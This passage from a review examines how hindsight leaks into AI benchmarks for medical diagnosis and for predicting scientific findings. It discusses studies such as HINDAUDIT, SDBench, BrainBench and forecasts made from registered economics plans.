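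The second text does not mention a clot, so a filter that searches for the diagnosis would let it through, yet most doctors would think of a clot at once. If the man mentioned the flight and the calf as soon as he arrived, a benchmark may fairly include them. But a doctor may have asked about them only after a scan had shown the clot, and the finished text would read the same in both cases.

### How much the case text helps

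Zhu and colleagues published their audit, HINDAUDIT, in November 2026. It uses MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records from Boston. They selected 27,489 emergency admissions from the 50 most common diagnostic categories, leaving out injuries and mental illness, and used most of these to train statistical models. The main comparison covers 1,053 test patients who had both a triage record and a rewritten summary that passed the filter.

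Four language models read one description of each patient at a time and ranked the 50 categories. The shortest description gave only the patient's sex and main complaint. The presentation-time record added the triage nurse's measurements and the patient's allergies, earlier illnesses and family history. The benchmark-style summary followed the instructions used to write the summaries in DiagGym, a simulated hospital environment. The last description was the history section of the discharge summary. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked category was right.

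| Reader | Sex and complaint | Presentation-time record | Benchmark-style summary | Discharge history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.2 | 23.1 | 37.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.5 | 24.4 | 39.3 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.8 | 27.5 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Phi-4 | 27.3 | 26.7 | 41.9 | 47.2 |
| Average of the four | 25.2 | 25.4 | 39.7 | 45.3 |
| Average, diagnosis terms deleted | 20.1 | 21.4 | 36.1 | 41.7 |
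| Average, replication on other patients | 23.5 | 25.0 | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| Word-based classifier | 35.0 | 33.1 | 48.1 | 55.1 |

The models' average accuracy was 14.2 points higher with the summary than with the presentation-time record, and 19.8 points higher with the discharge history. These scores measure how much a text helps a reader find the answer. They are not a measure of what AI can do in a clinic, because the models are small open ones and choosing among 50 broad categories is a crude test of diagnosis.

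Zhu and colleagues found this gap while exploring their data, after their planned tests of the simulator had come out negative. They therefore wrote down, before running a replication, that both gaps had to be statistically significant and at least 5 points wide in a second group of patients. Among the 1,091 patients in that group, the gaps were 11.1 and 18.1 points. The replication makes a chance finding unlikely, but it does not show that the gap would be as large elsewhere, because both groups came from the same hospital database.

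Deleting diagnosis terms from every description lowered all the scores by 3 to 5 points but left the gaps at 14.8 and 20.3 points. In the tribunal study, most of the score also survived the removal of telltale phrases. In the hospital summaries, the words that helped the classifier most were largely symptoms, synonyms and abbreviations. "Melena", the black stool that results from bleeding in the gut, pointed to gastrointestinal haemorrhage, and "flatus" pointed to a blocked intestine. A filter for diagnosis names is not designed to catch such words. The language model used as the filter also missed some names, as 46.9 percent of the summaries it passed as free of the diagnosis still contained a word from the researchers' own list of diagnosis terms.

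The style of the text explains little of the gap. When Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite the presentation-time record as a narrative, using the same instructions as for the benchmark-style summary, accuracy rose by 1.5 points. The wording of the prompt mattered more. With a different prompt, the one model they retested gained 10.0 points from the summary instead of 14.9, and 7.1 from the discharge history instead of 20.7.

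The gap was widest for conditions that doctors usually confirm with a scan or procedure. The summary raised accuracy by 48 points for intestinal obstruction, 45 for abdominal hernia and 34 for stroke caused by a blocked artery. It gave no advantage for headache or for nausea and vomiting, where the complaint and the diagnosis are nearly the same. One would expect this pattern if the scan result had influenced how doctors wrote the history, but also if these patients had described distinctive symptoms on arrival that a triage nurse had no room to record.

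Six models also took the test as agents. They read one of the descriptions, ordered up to eight examinations, received the real results and then gave a diagnosis. They averaged 30.7 percent starting from the presentation-time record, 37.9 percent from the summary and 43.2 percent from the discharge history. Real test results narrowed the gap but did not close it. Only second and third place swapped in the ranking of the six agents, but in the Strasbourg comparison the choice of text affected which model looked best. A hospital benchmark with a leak may still show which of two agents is stronger if they are far apart, but its scores are a poor guide to how often either would be right at the bedside.

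### Why the gap is an upper bound

Some of the improvement from the summary must come from information that a doctor could have obtained by asking, rather than from hindsight. The presentation-time record that Zhu and colleagues reconstructed leaves out the patient's own account of the illness, which every emergency doctor has, as well as the patient's medication list and social circumstances. They could not include a note that an emergency doctor wrote at the time, because MIMIC-IV contains none.

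Hindsight would account for about 5 of the 14 points between the triage record and the summary if the models would have scored 35 percent with a doctor's note from the first hour, and about 12 if they would have scored 28 percent. The data do not favour either figure. The 14 and 20 points are therefore the most that hindsight could have contributed in this comparison, and the true contribution could be much smaller.

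Even this limit assumes that the presentation-time record contains no hindsight, but it may contain some. Its list of earlier illnesses comes from the discharge summary, and 32 percent of the records contain a diagnosis term, though sometimes because the patient had a known chronic condition. This probably matters little, since the models did almost as well when they were given only the patient's sex and complaint.

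### Telling the simulator the diagnosis

Designers have worried most about the simulator, because a program given the diagnosis might reveal it. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained a statistical classifier on real laboratory results to predict a patient's diagnostic category, then ran it on simulated results for 460 patients. If having the diagnosis made a simulator's results more revealing, the classifier should have been more accurate on those results.

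It hardly did. Across five simulators, adding the diagnosis to the simulator's input improved the judge's accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Simulated results were also less informative than real ones, even when the simulator knew the diagnosis. The researchers expressed this as the share of the real signal that the simulated results retained:

retention = (p_simulated − 0.02) / (p_real − 0.02)

Here p is the average probability that the judge gave to the correct category, and 0.02 is the value for guessing among 50 categories. If p were 0.22 with real results and 0.07 with simulated ones, retention would be 25 percent. General-purpose language models instructed to act as a simulator retained 16 to 32 percent, or 43 to 62 percent when measured with a more flexible judge. DiagGym's simulator, trained on hospital records, retained about three quarters.

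These figures describe the information in the laboratory results, which an agent might use differently from the judge. The planned test with an agent could not show whether it does. The agent was right 20.7 percent of the time with real results and 19.6 percent of the time with none, so it made little use of the results.

Zhu and colleagues then looked at 175 patients in eight categories that doctors usually diagnose from blood and urine tests, such as kidney failure. In this subgroup, a larger agent did use the test results. It ranked the right category first 4.0 points more often when the simulator was given the discharge history and the diagnosis than when it was given only the sex and complaint. With the fully informed simulator, the agent also ranked the right category in its top five 8.0 points more often than with the patients' real results. The researchers chose this subgroup after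 the main test, did not correct for multiple comparisons, and could not separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the history.

Real patients often have some normal results where the disease would typically cause abnormal ones. The larger simulator changed 61 percent of these normal results to the typical abnormal value when it was given the history and diagnosis, and 39 percent when it was given only the sex and complaint. A few textbook values may be enough for an agent to reach the diagnosis, even if the rest of the panel is less informative than a real one. A simulator could therefore raise scores without revealing anything that a reviewer would recognise as a hint. The audit covered only laboratory values. Simulated scan reports are free text, which gives a program given the diagnosis more ways to hint at it.

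### Cases chosen because they have an answer

Many diagnostic benchmarks use published teaching cases instead of hospital records. The best known come from the clinicopathological conferences in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert reasons through a difficult case before a colleague reveals the diagnosis. Researchers have tested diagnostic programs on such cases since the 1950s.

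A teaching case must have an answer that a reader can reach from the text. The authors know the diagnosis and choose what to include accordingly, though they may leave in some misleading findings to keep the puzzle fair. Case reports also tend to present events out of order. *Forecasting Clinical Risk from Textual Time Series* (2025) warns that a model may therefore use information from after the point when it is supposed to make its prediction.

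*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) tested how much it helps GPT-5.5 to choose findings with the whole case in view. In one condition, the model asked for findings one at a time without knowing what they would show. In the other, it read the complete case without the official diagnosis, picked the most useful findings, and made a fresh diagnosis from them. The model was right in 33.1 percent of 181 cases after three requests, and in 73.5 percent when it used three findings chosen in hindsight.

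Part of that difference arose because some requests produced nothing new. When Ling allowed the hindsight method only as many findings as the other method had obtained, about two per case, it still reached 63.0 percent. The remaining gap of 30 points comes from which findings the model had. Someone writing a case report is at least as well placed to select findings as the model that had read everything, since the writer also knows the diagnosis. But the 30 points do not measure the leakage in any benchmark, because they also reflect how badly the model chose its questions, and because the main analysis depends on cases that it could solve when it saw everything.

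### The safeguards in SDBench

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tried to remove hindsight from teaching cases by making the model ask for each fact. Their benchmark, SDBench, uses 304 conference cases that the journal published between 2017 and 2025. The model starts with a summary of two or three sentences. It can then question a "gatekeeper", order tests from it, or commit to a diagnosis. The gatekeeper is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, that has the full case file, including the diagnosis. It is instructed to reveal only what a clinician could learn from that question or test, and to refuse requests that are vague or ask for an interpretation.

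The team noticed one subtle leak during its pilot. When the published case did not include a test, the gatekeeper at first replied that the result was not available. Case reports mainly list the tests that mattered, so the player could infer that the missing test would not help reach the diagnosis. The researchers changed the gatekeeper so that it invents a result consistent with the rest of the case without revealing that the result is invented.

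The team also had physicians review 508 of the gatekeeper's replies for hints. The physicians flagged eight as potentially problematic but decided after discussion that none had leaked the diagnosis. To guard against overfitting and memorisation, the team held back the 56 most recent cases until it had finalised its methods.

The review was a sensible check on whether the gatekeeper's replies were proper, but a proper reply can still reflect knowledge of the diagnosis. A reviewer would find no objectionable hint in an invented result that matches the textbook picture of the disease, yet such results may have helped the agent in the HINDAUDIT subgroup. Nobody has measured whether o4-mini makes results more typical in this way. For findings that appear in the published case, the gatekeeper can only pass on what the authors chose to report.

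Players receive the opening summary without asking a question. One summary describes a man in Argentina with fever, respiratory failure, shadows on his lungs and a hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) of 56.9 percent. A player can reasonably assume that the country and the hematocrit matter, because so short a text has little room for irrelevant details. A doctor meeting the same patient would have dozens of measurements and no one to point out which ones matter.

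The patients are also a selected group. None of the 304 was healthy or had a harmless complaint, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a system finds disease where there is none. A system that always suspects something unusual would do well on these cases but would order many unnecessary tests in general practice, where most patients who report tiredness do not have a rare disease.

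Microsoft's system MAI-DxO, which has a language model play a panel of doctors, reached 79.9 percent accuracy at moderate cost and 85.5 percent at its most accurate setting. Twenty-one generalist physicians averaged 19.9 percent on the 56 recent cases, but the researchers did not let them use search engines, colleagues or textbooks. In October 2026, after the study had passed peer review, Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, down from four times in the 2025 version of the paper.

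Leakage alone probably does not explain such a large lead, since the physicians saw the same summaries and questioned the same gatekeeper. They may have been worse at exploiting the conventions of a teaching case, but the study cannot show this. As with the tribunal benchmark, comparing results with those of people who received the same inputs does not measure how much hindsight those inputs contained.

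### Complete information and its limits

*MedReaMM* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark without a gatekeeper. The model receives the patient's full history, test results and images, and must give a ranked list of ten diagnoses. Wei, Chen and colleagues say that this tests how well a model draws a conclusion from assembled evidence and leaves out the skill of gathering it. They collected 2,867 cases and kept 625, most of them from leading medical journals.

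Three medical students checked each case for leaks. They looked for the diagnosis in the text or captions, for captions that interpreted an image, and for images from after the diagnosis, such as one showing recovery. The team removed a case if at least two students flagged it, so a case flagged by only one could stay in. The students' agreement was substantial, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Two senior physicians then checked that the input matched the original report and contained enough information to support the diagnosis. The team dropped the case if either physician thought it failed either check.

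The students' checks should catch most explicit leaks, but they do not address the selection of facts. The physicians' check makes that selection stricter, because it guarantees that the answer can be found in the text. A real patient's records may lack the decisive finding, and a good doctor then says that the cause is still unclear. MedReaMM has no cases in which that would be the right answer.

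Even so, most of the 23 models that Wei and colleagues tested had the right diagnosis among their ten guesses less than half the time, so a benchmark can contain hindsight and still be hard. Low scores are decent evidence that a model has trouble combining text and images, since it failed despite any help from the author's selection. High scores would be harder to interpret, because that selection may have contributed to them.

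### Rare diseases

Treatments can reveal a diagnosis as clearly as symptoms. If a history mentions that a patient improved on penicillamine, a drug that removes copper from the body, a doctor will think of Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the liver and brain. According to Zhu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Auditing evaluation artifacts and data leakage* that language models infer rare diseases from treatments mentioned in narratives written in retrospect. MedReaMM's text check looks only for the diagnosis itself, so a treatment that reveals the diagnosis could pass if the extraction step had left it in.

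Many programs that diagnose rare diseases have a further problem because they compare a patient's symptoms with a database of each disease's known features. Curators compile these features partly from published case reports, which may include the test patient's own. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) traced 370 patients in one widely used test set and found that for 199 of them, the database entry for the correct disease cited the patient's own case report.

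Leakage can raise scores substantially. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) measured how often a search program ranked the correct disease first in 10,345 cases. For extremely rare diseases, the success rate fell from 49.4 to 25.6 percent when the disease entries excluded information from the patient's own report. For less rare diseases, whose entries draw on more patients, it fell only from 41.9 to 31.4 percent. A stricter control removed every feature that the patient's report supported, even if other reports also supported it, and the rate for extremely rare diseases fell to 5.2 percent. That figure is too low as an estimate of real performance, because a doctor seeing a new patient could legitimately use features known from earlier patients.

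### What models do with the evidence

Hindsight can also affect the reader of a record. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people who learn an outcome judge the earlier evidence differently. In *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*, Matsuura and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect in language models by showing them data from a patient's future. Their study concerns the model's judgment and HINDAUDIT concerns how the test is built, but both give reasons to keep later information out of the input.

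A model can misuse evidence even when none of it comes from the future. In July 2026, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, examined how five open models responded to separate pieces of evidence in 900 cases. They showed each model different combinations of a patient's findings and recorded its margin, meaning how strongly it preferred a diagnosis over the closest alternative. For two findings a and b, they calculated an interaction:

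interaction = margin(a and b) − margin(a) − margin(b) + margin(neither)

If pneumonia's margin were 0 with neither fever nor cough, 1 with either alone and 4 with both, the interaction would be 2. The two findings together would raise the margin by 4, which is 2 more than the sum of their separate effects.

Five medical reviewers examined 130 strong interactions from one dataset and judged 111 clinically valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid or shortcut-like. All 11 came from a group of 20 in which the absence of something had strengthened an unrelated diagnosis. For example, "no recent travel" made models more confident of an asthma attack. Liao and colleagues deliberately sampled suspicious interactions, so 11 in 130 is not an estimate of how common such errors are.

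In one of their cases, a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, greatly increased the models' confidence that the patient had it too. Without that line, one model kept the diagnosis by a much smaller margin and another changed its answer. Family history is legitimate evidence, and the patient could have mentioned it on arrival. But a doctor who already knows the patient has myasthenia gravis is more likely to ask about relatives with the disease and write down the answer.

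Liao and colleagues also found that the models ranked differently by accuracy than by how strongly they relied on evidence that supported the correct diagnosis. Even a benchmark with no hindsight in its text would therefore leave some doubt about how a model reached its answers.

### Diagnosis from records made at the time

Hospital records allow a more realistic test if researchers use only what staff had written by a certain moment. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) did this at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They randomly selected 80 emergency patients from a two-week period and were able to retrieve records for 79. They took each record as it stood at triage, after the emergency doctor's evaluation, and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

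OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians read the same records and listed up to five possible diagnoses at each stage. Two other physicians established the final diagnosis from the whole record, including later visits, and graded the lists without being told who had written them. The graders mostly said they could not tell whether a list came from a person or a model. The table gives the percentage of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

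| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8 | 54.4 | 48.1 |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 69.6 | 60.8 | 50.6 |
| Admission | 79.7 | 75.9 | 68.4 |

At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed 52 patients and the better physician 43. With so few patients, each percentage has a margin of error of around 10 points. The version published in *Science* in April 2026, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, has similar results. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, it covered 76 cases, and at triage the model was right in 67.1 percent of them and the physicians in 50.0 to 55.3 percent. The model is now two years old, so these figures do not show what current systems can do.

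Staff wrote these notes while the patients were still in their care, so the study avoids the main fault of discharge summaries. Some shortcuts remain, because the triage data included a "presumptive diagnosis" and the later records contained the treating doctors' own reasoning and plans. This information is not hindsight, and a second opinion may legitimately draw on it. But a model could score well at the later stages by repeating what the treating doctor thought, so the triage results are better evidence of independent judgment.

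The choice of patients did depend on later events, which nobody knew for certain at triage. The study included only people who ended up on a general medical ward or in intensive care, and left out those whom doctors examined and sent home. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, which is not the same as making decisions about a patient in real time.

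HINDAUDIT lacked notes like the ones the emergency doctors wrote in this study. MIMIC-IV comes from the same hospital, so researchers with access to the full records could score a model on both the emergency notes and the discharge histories of the same patients. The difference between the two scores would be a much better estimate of the effect of hindsight than the current upper bound. The researchers would need to check when each note was finished, because a doctor who completes the history after seeing the scan has some hindsight too.

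In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases in stages, covering each patient's whole stay. The cases included 96 admissions to a Chinese heart department and 96 from MIMIC-IV. At each stage, a model saw only the facts that doctors could have known by then and had to recommend tests, treatment and next steps. If the timing of a fact was uncertain, the researchers released it on the latest plausible day. They never showed the models the treating doctors' assessments, plans or diagnoses.

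This removes the treating doctors' stated opinions, but the choice of tests still partly reflects them. Doctors order tests because of what they suspect, and the record contains results only for the tests they ordered. If it includes a scan of the lung arteries, a model can infer that somebody was worried about a clot, whatever the scan showed.

The main finding was that a correct final diagnosis did not mean the earlier care would have been safe. Among cases where the model's final diagnosis was acceptable, 55.2 percent of the Chinese cases and 76.2 percent of the MIMIC-IV cases included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Common faults were failing to recommend urgent treatment and settling on a diagnosis too early.

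Here the risk of hindsight bias is in the grading, because the language model and the physicians who rated each decision knew the final diagnosis. Chen and colleagues told the grading model to judge decisions on the evidence available at the time and not to penalise a model for missing a diagnosis that the evidence did not yet support. Such instructions may not remove the bias entirely. Having physicians who do not know the diagnosis rate some of the decisions would show how much remains.

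In a prospective trial, the diagnosis cannot leak into the tool's input, because it is not yet known when the tool gives its advice. Results from such trials are mixed. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which nurses with an AI triage tool were better at identifying patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil Science, 2026) describes another trial, in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

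These trials measure what doctors and nurses achieve with a tool, so a disappointing result does not prove that hindsight had inflated the tool's earlier scores. Staff may not have used the tool. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that tired doctors in an emergency department stopped opening an accurate tool as their shifts went on. To find out whether a tool matches its benchmark score in practice, a trial would also have to record the tool's diagnosis for every patient, even when nobody looked at it.

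## Tests of scientific judgment built from finished research

In a prospective trial, an AI tool has to give its diagnosis before anyone knows the answer. Researchers could test models on experiments in the same way, by asking for a prediction after an experiment is planned but before its result exists. But plans are harder to collect than papers, and most researchers who test whether models can predict findings have started from papers.

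A paper is post-outcome text even without its results section. By the time scientists write it, they know which of their measures changed, and they tend to introduce the study in a way that leads up to that change. Suppose a team wants to know whether letters to households affect electricity use. The plan for this invented study might read:

> We will send 4,000 households a monthly letter comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. We will measure total use, early-evening use, indoor temperature and sign-ups for home energy advice.

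A test question based on the finished paper might read:

> People may find it easier to shift their electricity use than to reduce it. Households received a monthly letter comparing their use with their neighbours'. How did the letters affect use between 5 and 8 p.m.?

The question doesn't state the result, but most readers would still guess that evening use fell and total use did not. Someone working from the plan would see four measures, with no hint about which one mattered. Publication is also selective. If nothing had changed, the team might never have written a paper, so a model that always predicts an effect has an advantage on published studies.

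### Altered abstracts

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called BrainBench. Each item pairs a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a copy that reports a different finding. The background and method are the same in both, and the test taker has to pick the original.

Human experts simply chose one. For the models, the researchers calculated how surprising each version was, using a measure called perplexity:

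perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. If a model's perplexity is 1.46 for one version and 2.17 for the other, the first version counts as its choice, and the difference in perplexity serves as its confidence. Luo and colleagues found that models beat neuroscientists at this task, and that a model they had tuned on the neuroscience literature did even better.

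Using recent abstracts makes it less likely that a model has already read them, but it does not remove the effect of framing. Researchers wrote each background after seeing their data, so the altered finding follows an introduction written for a different result. A model might notice the mismatch without being able to predict the experiment's result. Testing models on the findings alone could not establish whether this happens. A drop in accuracy would show that models need the background, but not whether they rely on its information about the experiment or on its framing.

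Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, consider BrainBench easy, noting that even a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, scores above 80 percent. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports the stranger result that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well. These models cannot have followed the argument from method to finding as a scientist would, and the paper concludes that language models are general pattern learners. The patterns could be facts about the brain or habits in how neuroscientists write abstracts, and BrainBench scores do not distinguish between the two.

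### Which of two AI methods works better

Wen and colleagues designed a harder test for AI research. A model reads summaries of two competing methods and a list of benchmarks, then predicts which method will win on more of the benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the methods and results from conference papers and wrote the summaries, which it was told to write without mentioning any results. The test set has 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method that appeared after June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of GPT-4.1, the study's main model.

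Authors describe their own method at length and its rivals briefly, which could give away which method did better, so the team had each method summarized from the paper that first proposed it. Sixteen students then checked the test items against the papers. They mostly corrected wrong labels, such as those that treated a higher score as better on a measure where lower is better.

The list of benchmarks could still leak the outcome. It comes from the results of the paper that compared the two methods, and the researchers may have chosen benchmarks on which their method did well. If most of the benchmarks involve long documents, a method built for long documents is a good guess for the winner.

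Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs raised its score from about 52 percent to 77 percent. On 45 pairs about language processing, the fine-tuned system got 29 right (64 percent) and the majority vote of five experts got 22 right (49 percent). Each of these last two percentages has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Wen and colleagues describe the untuned models as no better than random guessing, but their scoring rule makes this hard to judge. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. Tossing a coin for each order would score 25 percent, so a model scoring 52 percent may have had some ability to pick the winner.

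The team looked for shortcuts by splitting the test set according to whether a superficial cue pointed to the winner or the loser. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer method had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing summaries did not mislead the system much. The team then used a language model to generate hundreds of other cues, of which 289 were usable. On average, the system was right 81.3 percent of the time when the cue pointed to the winner and 68.5 percent when it pointed to the loser.

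One of the larger gaps concerned specialised methods. The system was right in 80.6 percent of pairs in which the more specialised method had won, and in 62.0 percent of the others. Wen and colleagues call such biases slight and potentially justifiable. One would also expect this gap if the benchmark list leaked the outcome, because people who invent a specialised method usually test it on its speciality. A partial-input baseline could check this by giving a model only the benchmarks and a few words on the topic of each method, which is too little to answer properly. If the model still scored well, the list would be leaking some of the answers.

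A 2026 successor, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, takes its labels from Papers with Code, a defunct website that collected benchmark results. Small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models on its test. A public leaderboard depends less on any one team's choice of comparisons, but the researchers matched its entries to claims in papers, so the test still drew on research that somebody had finished and chosen to report.

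### Unpublished studies

When a model does suspiciously well on a paper, researchers often assume it memorised the paper. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, an online post about predicting the contents of finished safety papers, said Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised one paper, but a commenter pointed out that this paper came out two months after the model's release. If the model did anticipate the paper, it must have relied on its knowledge of the field or on hints in the part it had seen.

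Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 35 unpublished studies, whose results it was less likely to have memorized. The studies came from an earlier project in which a language model and a group of researchers each proposed new ways of prompting models, and experts spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. After ties were removed, the system got 21 of 33 pairs right, or 63.6 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 78 percent, so the result is compatible with both guessing and the 77 percent the system scored on published work.

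Although these studies were unpublished, the input text was still written after the results were known. The experts had written up each project as a paper, including its results, and Wen and colleagues took their summaries from those papers. The original proposals would have been a cleaner source because they were written before the experiments. Scoring the system on both would be a paired-text comparison like the one for Strasbourg, although 33 pairs could reveal only a very large difference.

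Survey experiments are better suited to this kind of test because the wording shown to participants is written before anyone responds. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used language models to simulate people's responses, mostly in survey experiments from psychology and political science, and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The work was first released in 2024 and published in *Nature* in 2026. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across many experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so a model that reads only their survey wording can neither recall the results nor pick them up from the researchers' account.

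By contrast, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, drew all 276 of their experiments from well-known economics publications. Their system predicted 78 percent of outcomes correctly, but did worse on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Every experiment had been published, and a model could have read about many of them, so the 78 percent is weak evidence of how well the system would predict experiments that have yet to produce a result.

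### Forecasts from registered plans

Economists often publicly register the plan of an experiment before they have results. In November, Vivalt (2026) used such plans for the most careful of these tests, reported in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* She included only studies whose findings first became public in 2026. Claude Opus 5 turned each plan into questions about the size of specific effects, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. Neither model had access to the resulting paper. Six models then made forecasts without internet access.

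The table gives the mean squared error for the 21 papers released since May 2026, with effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome. Lower is better.

| Forecaster | Reported cutoff | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.0235 |
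| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.0213 |
| Average effect in the other papers | – | 0.0348 |
| Zero every time | – | 0.0400 |

Astra's error was 39 percent lower than that of a forecaster who always predicts the average effect in the other papers. Its median error was small, at 0.053 standard deviations. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the 80 percent intervals contained the reported effect between 74.7 and 82.9 percent of the time.

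Some of the remaining error comes from the experiments themselves, because a finite sample gives only an estimate of the true effect. Vivalt removes this part by subtracting the squared standard error (SE) of each estimate before averaging:

adjusted error = average of [(forecast − reported effect)² − SE²]

If a model forecasts 0.10 and the paper reports 0.20 with a standard error of 0.08, the squared error is 0.0100, of which 0.0064 is expected sampling noise. On the questions where the error could be adjusted for this noise, Astra's error was 0.0145, 55 percent lower than the 0.0323 for the average of the other papers.

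To screen for leaks, Vivalt dated the first release of each paper, searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports, and asked the models whether they recalled any results. They recalled some for papers she had already excluded, but none for the papers she kept. In the table, Opus 4.6 did almost as well as Astra even though its training data ended eight months earlier, which is further evidence against leakage. The models also beat the average after Vivalt removed up to about half of the papers, starting with those they had forecast best.

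A registered plan can leak the outcome if researchers edit it after seeing the results, and Vivalt acknowledges that some may have done so. Some plans also contained pilot findings, which a forecaster could legitimately use. The results were similar when papers with such plans were excluded.

The scored questions are also a selected group. The plans yielded 14,103 questions, but the main analysis covers only 1,459, mostly because the others had no clear match in the finished paper. The models were given text written before the results, but the choice of which questions to score depended on what the paper later reported. In the electricity example, if the paper had reported only evening use, the questions about indoor temperature would have been dropped. It is hard to say whether this selection raises or lowers the scores. Researchers may leave out effects close to zero, which a cautious model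 might have forecast well. Vivalt limits her conclusions to outcomes that papers reported.

She has both the plan and the paper for each study, so she could write questions from the paper, with the results removed, and put them to the same models. The difference in error between these questions and the ones written from the plan would directly measure how much the framing of a finished paper helps.

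AI researchers have no comparable habit of registering studies, but laboratories keep logs. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses records of more than 2,600 experiments from nine research environments. The experiments took over 171,000 GPU-hours. Giving models lessons from earlier experiments in an environment raised the rank correlation between their predictions and the results by 0.27. A log can include failures that a paper would omit, and it can be used for a fair forecasting test as long as the description of each experiment was final before the run.

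### A safeguard that can leak

Attempts to prevent memorisation can introduce hindsight. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) tested whether language models could help reconstruct 26 published causal networks, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first influences the second. To keep the models from reciting famous networks, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 rename and describe the variables. In a well-known network about lung disease, "asia" became "endemic_travel".

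Claude had access to the correct network and the original paper when it wrote these descriptions. The new name is more informative than the old one because it suggests why a trip to Asia would matter to a doctor. When the models found a true connection, they got its direction right 96 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for statistical algorithms working from data.

Kitson and Constantinou restricted the descriptions to what a practitioner would know, but acknowledge that some causal implications may have remained. The effect could be small, since no hint is needed to see that travel comes before an infection. Repeating the test with descriptions written by someone who had seen only the list of variables would show how much of the 96 percent depends on Claude's wording.

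### When the answer key is an opinion

A researcher choosing between two proposals has no results to go on, so a benchmark of such choices needs an answer key other than results. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) used the rate at which papers collect citations. Frontier models predicted this rate poorly from summaries of the papers, but the team suspects that citations are a flawed proxy for good research choices. Citations also depend on a paper's results, which nobody knows when choosing a project.

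*SoundnessBench* (2026) takes its labels from ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers judge finished papers. A reviewer may mark a paper down for a weakness that only appeared in its experiments, while the model sees only a proposal. The labels therefore contain hindsight that the input lacks, which may make a good judge look worse. To examine this, the study also had experts judge some of the proposals without the finished papers. Against the expert labels, the score of one open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, depended heavily on how severe it was told to be. With one prompt, it recognised every sound proposal but only 5.4 percent of the weak ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 74.4 percent of the sound ones and 55.6 percent of the weak ones.

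*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) avoids hindsight in both the input and the label. The benchmark measures how often models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions about safety research. Ten researchers then scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The proposals existed before the labels, and nobody had carried them out, so there was no result to leak.

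The labels record what researchers prefer, which may differ from what would have worked. Baig and colleagues chose this measure because safety research often has no ground truth and a model that predicts expert preferences could replace some expert feedback. But a high score would not show that the model can predict which projects will succeed.

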